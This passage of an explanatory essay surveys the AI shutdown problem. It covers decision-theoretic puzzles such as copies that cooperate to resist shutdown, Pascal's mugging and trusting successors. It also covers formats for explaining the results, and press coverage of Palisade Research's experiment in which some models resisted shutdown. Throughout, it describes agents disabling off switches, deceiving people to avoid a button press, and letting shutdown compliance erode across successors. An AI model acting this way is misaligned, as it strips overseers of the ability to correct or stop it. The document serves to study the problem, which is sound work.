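Harms (2026) reverses this answer in *Should Corrigibility Edge Cases Provoke Shutdown?*, published in November. He now thinks the agent should stop acting on the world but continue to observe and think, because if it is wrong about the death, people can correct it more easily while it can still listen. He calls this his best guess and describes a debate with someone whose view is close to his old one.

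If the principal has only been out of contact, the new answer seems better, because the agent can resume work when they return. If the principal is dead, a capable agent remains switched on with nobody in charge. If somebody claims to be the successor, the agent has to decide whether to believe them. An agent that shuts down avoids that decision, but somebody else then has to decide who may restart it.

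Neither answer settles what to do about unfinished work. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping suddenly could hurt people, a point Soares and colleagues made about shutdown. If it finishes the building, it keeps acting when its principal can no longer correct it.

A principal can prepare for some of these cases by naming a successor and leaving instructions. That may not help in a related case Harms describes, in which an agent is switched on for the first time and believes its designers have left an important part of corrigibility undefined. If the missing part is the definition of its principal, the agent doesn't know whose instructions to follow.

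## Which unsolved problems in decision theory affect control?

Even if designers rank an agent's goals correctly, its behaviour still depends on how it turns goals and beliefs into choices. Decision theorists disagree about how an agent should treat other agents that reason as it does, and how much weight it should give to tiny probabilities. They also lack a full account of how an agent can trust a successor or reason about a world that includes the agent itself. How an agent handles each of these problems can change what it does about its off switch.

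### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which a person faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box. Otherwise, she left it empty.

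Three theories give different reasons for choosing:

- Evidential decision theory favours the action that would be the best news. Taking only the opaque box is a sign that it is full, so this is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. The person takes one box.
- Causal decision theory favours the action with the best effects. The choice can't change what is already in the box, so taking both yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. The person takes both.
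- Functional decision theory treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would be best. The predictor has worked out what the same function will produce, just as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The person takes one box.

The evidential and functional theories disagree about other cases. In one hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Causal and functional agents both smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on anybody's reasoning.

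With these sums of money, the evidential and causal theories conflict as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that a real predictor could reach this accuracy using ordinary statistical patterns, and that people should then take both boxes. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. The simulation's choice would determine what goes in the box, and the person couldn't tell whether they were the simulation or the original, so they would have a causal reason to take only that box.

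Anyone who has an AI agent's code can run a second copy of the agent, but nobody can yet simulate a person's thoughts. AI agents may therefore routinely face situations that would be very unusual for a person.

### Agents that reason alike

Conitzer applies this to an agent whose main goal is its own shutdown. Other AI systems are probably in the same position, and the agent could help them shut down just before shutting itself down.

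Suppose two such agents each have a 50% chance of shutting themselves down without help. Helping the other lowers an agent's own chance by 5 percentage points and raises the other's by 30. A causal agent doesn't help, because helping lowers its own chance whatever the other agent does. An evidential agent helps, because it reasons that if it helps, the other probably will too, and if both help, each has a 75% chance of shutdown. A functional agent also helps, because it regards both choices as outputs of the same function.

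Neither agent cares whether the other shuts down, but both may interfere with computers unrelated to their own task. Conitzer suggests that giving the agent the goal of shutting itself down without help from other AI systems might be enough. He doesn't expect such reasoning from today's AI, but points out that people could misjudge how sophisticated a more capable system's thinking is.

### When dominance reasoning fails

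The causal argument for taking both boxes is a dominance argument, which says an agent should choose an option that is better in every possible case. Such arguments fail for Joyce's driver, who would rather keep the $10 whether or not the windscreen gets smashed. Suppose a new windscreen costs $400 and paying for protection lowers the chance of damage from 50% to 5%. The average cost is 0.5 × $400 = $200 if the driver refuses and $10 + 0.05 × $400 = $30 if the driver pays.

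Dominance arguments work only if the choice doesn't affect which case occurs. Everyone agrees that the driver's choice does affect this. In Newcomb's problem, the theories differ on whether a non-causal connection between the choice and the case also counts.

A neutral agent's choice also affects which case occurs, but as Thornley argues, an agent with no preference between a long life and a short one isn't making a mistake by ignoring this effect.

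This defence works under all three theories, but neutral agents also need resistance to give a worse result at some length of life and a better result at none. Whether it does can depend on the theory. The paperclip agent makes 1 paperclip in a short life or 3 in a long one if it allows shutdown, and 0 or 2 if it resists. Suppose it has nine copies that face the same choice and reason in the same way, and it wants as many paperclips as possible, whoever makes them. Each copy makes an average of 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists.

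| | All allow shutdown | All resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average made by the nine copies | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| Total if this agent has a short life | 11.8 | 16.2 |
| Total if this agent has a long life | 13.8 | 18.2 |

A causal agent ignores this table, because its choice doesn't change what the copies do. It allows shutdown, because it still makes one more paperclip that way. An evidential or functional agent resists, because resisting goes with a higher total at both lengths. POST doesn't prevent this, since the agent is comparing lives of the same length. The designer would have to make the agent causal or make it care only about its own paperclips.

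Building agents to follow causal decision theory wouldn't remove every such problem. Thornley notes that a causal agent can still treat its survival as evidence of its power, or arrange in advance how it will respond to news. Both problems arise because the agent considers what would be true if it ran for a given time, rather than what its own choice reveals.

With utility indifference, the designer has to choose between evidence and causes for the button as well as for the agent's own actions. The coin-watching arm is attractive to an agent only if the agent's correcting term depends on what an unpressed button is evidence of, not on what would happen if the button stayed unpressed.

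### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

In a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells a version in which the mugger makes a promise instead. Pascal's wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for it, and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver. His expected gain is

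(1,000 quadrillion ÷ 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 happy days,

so he hands over the wallet.

Treating bigger promises as less believable may not protect an AI that judges hypotheses by their simplicity. As Yudkowsky's post explains, a few symbols can define a number too long to write out with all the atoms in the known universe, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. An AI that follows its calculations would then pay the mugger, even though a person could simply walk away. Yudkowsky considers giving a lower probability to hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate. This would stop the mugger, but it might also imply that the galaxies are just lights on a painted backdrop.

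Fanaticism, in philosophy, means preferring a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good to a certain modest one. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that rejecting it also leads to severe problems. Suppose somebody repeatedly offers to multiply a prize by ten in return for cutting the current chance of winning it by 1%. Each trade looks good, but after 2,292 of them the chance is less than one in ten billion. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must refuse one of these trades or deny that a series of improvements is an improvement overall. Wilkinson adds that some ways of avoiding fanaticism make choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

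Such calculations could lead a robot in the off-switch game to ignore people. Suppose an action will almost certainly do 10 units of harm but has a one in a billion chance of doing a trillion units of good. Acting is worth about 1,000 − 10 = 990. Suppose also that a person always rejects the action when it is harmful, and rejects it with probability v when it is good. Deferring to them is then worth 1,000 × (1 − v). The robot acts without permission if v is greater than 1%, even though the person would almost certainly have been right to stop it.

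Neutrality is less exposed to this problem, because a neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to live longer, however much it could achieve with the extra time. But under Neutrality+, a vast result at one very unlikely length of life can outweigh everything else. Thornley's proof covers a finite number of possible lengths, and he notes that with an infinite number, designers would have to set the scales carefully.

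An upper limit on utility would protect an agent from Pascal's mugger. If nothing can be worth more than 100, a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of anything is worth almost nothing. But the limit doesn't make an agent willing to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson describe an agent that wants to make at least 1,000 paperclips. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the agent is 99.9% sure it has already made them. Counting them again, with time to make any that are missing, would raise its chance of success to 99.99%. Shutting down now is worth 0.999 and staying on is worth 0.9999, so the agent would sacrifice up to 0.0009 units of utility to avoid shutdown. That difference is small, but it is enough reason for the agent to disable its off switch if doing so is easy.

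Conitzer raises a similar concern about an agent whose goal is to press its shutdown button. If the button doesn't turn the agent off, the agent might press it over and over, or gather resources to make sure the button had been pressed. He suggests instead giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button.

### Trusting a successor

An agent that can build a more capable successor or improve its own code has to reason about a system without being able to predict exactly what it will do. This problem is called Vingean reflection. The LessWrong forum's page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched through possible moves, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares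 discuss the problem in a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the institute announced in *New report* (2015).

An agent could gain this trust by proving that its successor is safe. Suppose the agent activates a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, and the successor takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe. The agent then has to show that the successor proves only true statements.

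A theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents this. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't prove in general that its own reasoning is reliable, or that the reasoning of a successor with the same or stronger assumptions is. It could approve a successor with weaker assumptions, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

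*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes approving a particular action from giving a successor general permission to act, where the difficulty is worse. The paper suggests letting the successor think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. This would also help people keep control, because the part that authorises actions would stay the same.

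Later papers avoid part of the obstacle in other ways. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two logics that stay consistent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that an agent still can't fully certify a successor, but notes that reasoning with probabilities avoids some of the difficulty. The paper accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead.

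Even a complete solution might not ensure that an agent's successor accepts shutdown. The agent checks whether the successor will pursue the agent's goals, and accepting shutdown may not be one of them. For example, an agent with utility indifference leaves shutdown behaviour out of its successor if doing so saves any effort.

Restraint can also disappear without anyone intending it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that a self-improving system's true performance can fall even if its goals never change, because it relies on an imperfect measure of that performance. Suppose an agent accepts each successor that does at least as well on a programming test that doesn't cover shutdown requests. If each successor complies with 2% fewer requests than the one before, compliance falls from 100% to about 67% after 20 generations.

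An agent might also change how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would commit itself to taking only the opaque box if it could do so before the predictor makes her prediction, because the commitment would cause her to fill that box. An agent that can rewrite its own code can make such commitments by itself. So designers who make an agent causal to stop it from cooperating with its copies can't assume that it will stay causal.

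Neutral agents would probably make a less dangerous kind of commitment. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of learning that it can earn $100 and a 90% chance of learning that it can earn only $10. Its average earnings in a long life are $19. If it arranges to shut down immediately after the worse news, it earns $100 in nearly all its long lives. Thornley calls this kind of commitment fairly benign. The commitment doesn't threaten people, but they would lose the agent's work nine times out of ten.

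### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two kinds of agent. The first, such as the ideal learning agent AIXI, is outside its environment and can hold all of it in mind, like a person playing a video game. The second is part of its environment and made of the same materials, so it can't store a complete model of the world and has to reason about itself. Any real agent with an off switch is of the second kind.

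An agent that can predict its own choices can have trouble working out what would happen if it chose differently. Suppose it can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, it assigns zero probability to taking the $10. It then can't calculate the expected utility of taking the $10 in the usual way, because it would have to divide by zero.

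Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that looks for proofs about its options. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this is better, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The agent can reason as follows:

1. If S is provable, I will find the proof and take the $5.
2. I will then not take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so S will be true.
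3. Therefore, if S is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. It never discovers its mistake, because it never takes the $10. Similarly, an agent could refuse every shutdown because it believed that allowing one would ruin its project, and it would never find out that it was wrong.

Hudson's corrigibility transformation relies on a judgment of this kind. The agent's reward depends on how well its original goal would be met if it refused updates, but a successfully trained agent never refuses them. During training, it can learn from the times it refuses. Afterwards, it has to estimate the results of refusing, even though it may be certain that it won't refuse.

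An embedded agent is also uncertain about logical facts. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, as if the agent had already worked out everything that follows from what it knows. But an agent can have a successor's entire code and still not know whether the successor will obey a particular request, because working out the answer would take too long. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues made progress on this problem with logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. No efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from the method's mistakes while risking only a limited amount. The method is far too slow for practical use.

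Because the world is larger than the agent, the agent's hypotheses don't include the true description of the world. Demski and Garrabrant note that this undermines several theoretical guarantees. The problem also matters to the dispute about assistance games, where Russell argues that the agent's prior only has to include something close enough to what people want.

Finally, an agent's concepts may change as it learns, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis. Suppose an agent has learned that shutdown means its program stopping on one computer, and it later spreads its work over a hundred computers. If fifty of them stop, it's unclear whether the agent has shut down, and an agent that satisfies POST needs an answer to measure how long it ran before shutdown. Thornley's definition of shutdown as receiving a particular signal is less ambiguous, but designers still have to decide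 what happens if only some of the agent's copies receive it. Concepts such as obedience or human control are probably harder to preserve as the agent learns.

Soares and Fallenstein rejected the two standard formulations of decision theory, causal and evidential, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed counterfactuals about an agent's own choices as an open problem, along with corrigibility.

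### Which designs need an answer

The designs depend on these problems to different degrees.

| Design | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | A way to judge what would happen if nobody pressed the button, and a way to pass restraint on to successors | An upper limit on utility, if the expected values are finite |
| Assistance games | A prior close enough to the truth, and a sensible way to treat tiny probabilities | An answer to Newcomb's problem, if the robot has no copies |
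| Neutrality | A way to stop agents from cooperating with their copies to resist shutdown, and suitable weights for unlikely lengths of life | A proof that successors are safe, if the agent only makes exact copies |
| Shutdown-seeking agents | A way to stop them from helping similar agents or endlessly checking that they have succeeded | Trust in successors, if the agent shuts down before building any |
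| A separate shutdown module | Engineers who can verify it | All four solutions, if the agent can't get around it |

As Carey noted, the agent must also have no incentive to remove or avoid such a module. If the agent can do either, the designer again needs to know how it makes decisions.

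## Why are these results hard to explain and to picture?

These results are hard to explain because they use familiar words in technical senses, and because short summaries leave out the conditions the results depend on. They are hard to picture because a drawing of an agent's choice has to show time, probability and value together. The mathematics is often simple. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a retelling of the paper by Soares and colleagues, presents that paper's theorems about the shutdown button as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. The guide's author reports missing this when reading the original, and calls that paper's notation clunky.

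### Familiar words with technical meanings

In everyday speech, a preference is something a person feels. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term for behaviour, without claiming that ordinary preferences are only behaviour. A reader who misses this may object that machines can't prefer anything. "Utility" causes a similar problem because it sounds like usefulness, but an agent that has filled a warehouse with paperclips nobody wants may have very high utility.

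The title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* also uses "tend to" and "power" in technical senses. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions, which is not a claim about how often real machines take it. Their measure of power depends on which goals they average over. If they count only a goal that rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power.

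The score called NEUTRALITY and the condition called Neutrality have names that differ only in capitalization, but an agent can do well on one and not the other. If people always switched an agent off after one timestep, and the agent never gave anything up to change that, it would satisfy Neutrality and score 0 for NEUTRALITY. Similarly, an agent can have a perfect score for USEFULNESS without being very useful.

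Even the term "shutdown button" has two meanings. Pressing the button turns the agent off in Thornley's theorems, but in the gridworld experiments, as Thorstad describes them, the agent presses a shutdown button to make the game longer.

Thornley originally called his plan to train agents to satisfy POST the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. He now considers this "a terrible name". It is long, it invites jokes about completing the proposal before sharing it, and people often misunderstand incomplete preferences. It is also misleading, because Thornley expects the agents' preferences to be complete in the choices they face once people are using them. "POST" is shorter, but readers can't guess what it means.

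### Conditions that disappear in retelling

A public argument in 2019, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, shows how easily people can talk past each other about a theorem. Russell described a small formal model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the robot's best plan in this model includes pressing that button.

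Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, replied that killing people would be risky for a robot because they might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that he was talking about the model as he had defined it, which doesn't include retaliation. Russell was right about the model, but Zador's point matters outside it, because a robot has reason to interfere with people only if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so.

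Russell himself had left out such conditions in a Vanity Fair interview, which the AI researcher Yann LeCun quoted during the debate. Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, and that a coffee robot would kill someone who threatened it on the way. But the robot in the earlier example leaves its off switch alone if disabling it would leave the coffee cold, and an agent whose goal is to shut down has no lasting reason to preserve itself.

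It is easy to drop a condition when restating these results. The *Pedagogical Guide* correctly explains that an agent that expects more utility with its button unpressed might find and take an opportunity to make a press less likely. The guide then says, "in other words", that the agent *will* try to prevent the press. The mathematics shows only that such an opportunity is conceivable, and the agent may never have one.

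Other assumptions are hidden in the notation. Writing u(X) for the utility of X assigns every outcome a number. Any two outcomes are then either ranked or exactly tied, which rules out preferential gaps before the argument begins.

### One result in four forms

The result that unequal utilities can lead to interference is simple enough to present in several ways. The *Pedagogical Guide* turns it into a visit to a casino, where a gambler values every dollar equally. The casino offers a coin flip that pays $100 or $10, which is worth $55 on average. It then offers an upgrade that raises the chance of the larger prize to 75% but reduces that prize to $90. The upgrade is worth

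0.75 × $90 + 0.25 × $10 = $70,

so the gambler accepts. The larger prize represents what the agent gets if nobody presses its shutdown button, and the smaller prize what it gets if somebody does. Accepting the upgrade represents giving up some of the task's value to make a press less likely.

The casino example also shows why an agent might cause its own shutdown. Suppose the larger prize now represents the pressed case. A gamble with a 60% chance of $1,000 and a 40% chance of $10 is worth $604. Raising the chance of the $1,000 to 70% and cutting the smaller prize to $5 makes the gamble worth $701.50, so the gambler accepts again.

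If the prizes are equal, the gambler has no reason to pay to change the odds. In the guide's next game, a red box and a blue box each hold $100, and a coin flip decides which one the gambler gets. The casino offers to raise the chance of the red box to 75% if the gambler lets it cut the prize in the blue box to $90. The gambler refuses, because accepting would lower the average prize from $100 to $97.50.

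To explain utility indifference, the guide describes a game in which the gambler divides $100 between the boxes and an attendant then tops up the blue box to match the red one. The gambler puts everything in the red box, as if certain to get it. Another game shows what goes wrong if the compensation stays fixed after the agent learns something. The red box contains $50, and the blue box contains $100 if a hidden coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. The gambler gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button, which switches it for the red one. At first the two boxes are worth the same on average. When the attendant reveals that the coin landed tails, the gambler knows the blue box is empty and has a reason to press the button.

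The casino example shows that the argument doesn't depend on anything special about machines or survival. But it makes interference look harmless, because the casino offers the upgrade openly, whereas an agent might improve its odds by deceiving people. The example also has no obvious equivalent of preparing for a safe shutdown. The guide illustrates that problem with an AI that coordinates drones and lets them fall out of the sky when somebody shuts it down.

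A payoff table for the first gamble is more compact:

| | Button pressed | Button unpressed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 |
| Interfere | 10 | 90 |

This table explains an expected utility maximiser badly. Leaving the button alone is at least as good in both columns, so interference looks like a mistake until the reader learns that it lowers the chance of a press from 50% to 25%. The table explains a neutral agent well if the columns represent a short life and a long one, because that agent does choose by comparing them separately.

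A decision tree includes the probabilities and shows the order of events:

```
Agent chooses
├── Leave the button alone
│   ├── 50%  pressed    → 10
│   └── 50%  unpressed  → 100
└── Interfere
    ├── 25%  pressed    → 10
    └── 75%  unpressed  → 90
```

The tree shows that the agent acts before anybody presses the button, which is why an agent that always obeys the button can still interfere with it. But the reader has to work out the expected utilities, and the tree grows quickly. This one has four endpoints. If the agent faced the same two choices at every timestep until somebody pressed the button, the tree would have 3,070 endpoints after ten timesteps.

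In a probability mass diagram, the length of each bar represents a probability:

```
           pressed (█)   unpressed (░)
Leave      ████████ 10 ████████░░░░░░░ 100 ░░░░░░░░
Interfere  ███ 10 ███░░░░░░░░░░░░░ 90 ░░░░░░░░░░░░░
```

The effect of interference is easy to see because the dark section shrinks and the light one grows. It is harder to see whether the change is worth what is given up for it, because the values appear only as numbers.

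Thornley uses a diagram of this kind for his paperclip agent, with colours to show when shutdown happens. The number in each bar is the total number of paperclips, so the diagram doesn't show when the agent made them. For example, a 3 can stand for 1 paperclip at the first timestep and 2 at the second.

Drawing each bar's height in proportion to its value would show expected utility as an area. But it would also put short and long lives on a single scale, which would suggest that the agent prefers whichever bar is taller. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between lives of different lengths, so the clearest picture of an expected utility maximiser would misrepresent this agent.

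### Gridworlds, videos and causal diagrams

Gridworlds make time and value easy to see, because each move is a timestep, each coin has a value, and a reader can trace the agent's path. But a single path doesn't show how often the agent takes it. Thorstad draws two paths to explain an agent that chooses between them at random, and the reader has to imagine the random choice. The reader also needs to know that the small maze represents a whole life and that the button has nothing to do with people.

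Turner and colleagues use a more abstract picture, with points for states and arrows for actions. In one example, the agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, plus some extras. A reader can see, without calculating anything, why more goals favour going right. The picture doesn't show how likely an agent is to have any of those goals.

In a 2017 video for the YouTube channel Computerphile, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, imagines that a robot with a big red stop button is on its way to make tea and is about to crush a baby. When its owner runs to press the button, the robot fights them off because it can't make tea if it is switched off. If the owner makes pressing the button worth as much to the robot as making tea, the robot presses it at once because that is quicker. Viewers can follow the story without mathematics, but it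 doesn't show how large a difference in utility is enough to cause trouble, or how much utility the robot would lose by interfering with the button.

Causal influence diagrams are more precise. They usually represent an agent's decision as a square, an uncertain event as a circle and the agent's utility as a diamond, with arrows from causes to effects. In a diagram of the shutdown problem, one arrow runs from the agent's first action to the button press, and another runs from the button press to the agent's utility. The agent may therefore have a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Everitt uses such diagrams to look for possible incentives before anyone has settled on numbers. Holtman has used pairs of diagrams, one for the world the agent learns about and one for an altered world in which it plans.

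To read these diagrams, a person has to know that an arrow into a decision represents information available to the agent, and that no arrow shows how large an effect is or whether it is positive or negative. So an agent that wants its button pressed can have the same diagram as one that wants it left alone. The arrows can also remain when designers remove the reason to interfere by making the two utilities exactly equal.

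### What analogies assume about motives

Analogies are easier to remember than diagrams, but each brings in an assumption about what the agent wants.

| Analogy | Point it supports | Assumption about motives |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's coffee robot | A harmless goal can give an agent a reason to resist shutdown | Nothing matters to the robot except coffee |
| Thorstad's dog | An agent can want to carry on and still stop when asked | The dog cares what its owner wants |
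| LeCun's car without brakes | Sensible designers will include safeguards | The car has no reason to disable its brakes |
| Thornley's ice cream wheel | A neutral agent won't pay to change its chances | The customer has no preference between the flavours |
| Thorstad's tax dodger | A neutral agent overlooks something important | The tax dodger wants to stay out of jail |

The coffee robot and the dog support opposite conclusions because they have different motives. The robot would put the coffee down when asked if it cared enough about its owner's wishes, and the dog would swallow whatever it had found if it didn't care about them at all. The analogies help explain what each motive would lead to, but they aren't evidence about which motive a trained AI system will have.

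The ice cream wheel and the tax dodger are even more alike, since both involve paying to change the probability of some outcome. Paying makes no sense for the customer, who would be happy with any flavour, but it makes a lot of sense for the tax dodger, who would hate to go to jail. A neutral agent is like the customer, even though its users may care a lot about how long it runs.

LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, used the analogy of a car to argue that nobody would be stupid enough to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. But a car doesn't benefit if its brakes fail, and the shutdown problem concerns agents that might benefit from disabling a safeguard. Russell questioned whether designers would fit the right brakes. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and Russell replied that it stopped because clicks were the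 wrong objective, which capable engineers had discovered only after giving that objective to a powerful system.

### Formats that help lay readers

Research on medical risk suggests some ways to make the numbers clearer. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found that people solved problems about uncertain evidence, such as what a positive medical test means, much more often when the problems used natural frequencies instead of percentages. Natural frequencies are counts of cases, such as "8 out of 10 women with the disease". Later work by Mirta Galesic and colleagues found that icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with the affected cases marked, helped people understand how much a treatment reduces a risk. They also helped people who are less comfortable with numbers.

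The casino gamble is easy to rewrite in this form. If 100 agents leave their buttons alone, people press 50 of the buttons. Those 50 agents get 10 each and the other 50 get 100 each, for a total of 5,500. If 100 agents interfere with their buttons, people press only 25. Those 25 agents get 10 each and the other 75 get 90 each, for a total of 7,000. An icon array could show this as two grids of 100 buttons.

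Neither group of researchers tested explanations of the shutdown problem, and their tasks were different. A patient reading about a treatment usually knows which outcome is better and needs to understand how likely it is, whereas a reader of Thornley's argument has to take an unfamiliar agent's preferences as given and work out what it would do. Icon arrays could make the probabilities clear and still leave readers thinking that the agent fears death, as could decision trees and influence diagrams. Researchers could find out which format works best by showing people the same result in different formats and asking them to predict what the agent would do if its utilities changed.

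### From a study to a headline

Press coverage of the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, shows how an incentive can be reported as a wish to survive. The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* adds that the models "might be developing a new 'survival drive'". Further down, the article quotes the researchers' preferred explanation, that training may have taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions.

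Other outlets went further. The headline of ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* (2025) states as fact what the article describes only as a possibility. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* reports that some models "are learning to fight for their survival". Common Dreams' *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026), an opinion piece, introduces the subject with HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL says it is afraid while an astronaut disconnects it, so the comparison suggests fear as a motive, which the theorems don't need.

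Researchers, like journalists, use the language of life and death. Thornley describes trajectories as possible "lives" and shutdown as death. Thorstad, who is sceptical of the danger, summarises the First Theorem as a result about agents that think they can do more good by remaining alive. These words make the arguments much easier to read, but they also make it easy to forget that the agent may care only about coffee and not about its own survival.

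The Live Science article also leaves out details readers need to interpret its figures. It names four models that resisted shutdown but doesn't mention that the researchers tested thirteen.

Live Science and Thorstad also give very different figures for Grok 4. Live Science reports that the model's resistance rose from 93% to 97% after the researchers made their instructions stricter, and quotes an instruction that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad reports that the same wording reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%. The placement of the instruction may explain the difference. Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more when it was in the system prompt. Thorstad describes instructions in the user's message, while Live Science doesn't say where they appeared. The accounts may also draw on different versions of the study, since Live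 Science describes results from 2025 and Thorstad cites a version from 2026.

Thorstad separates three claims that a headline can easily confuse: some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, some future systems will probably do so unless people intervene, and future systems will resist even when continuing would cause a catastrophe. He thinks few people would dispute the first two. The experiment provides little evidence for the third, because the models were solving maths problems and continuing would have harmed nobody. A more accurate headline might have been "Some AI models ignore a shutdown warning to finish their maths problems".
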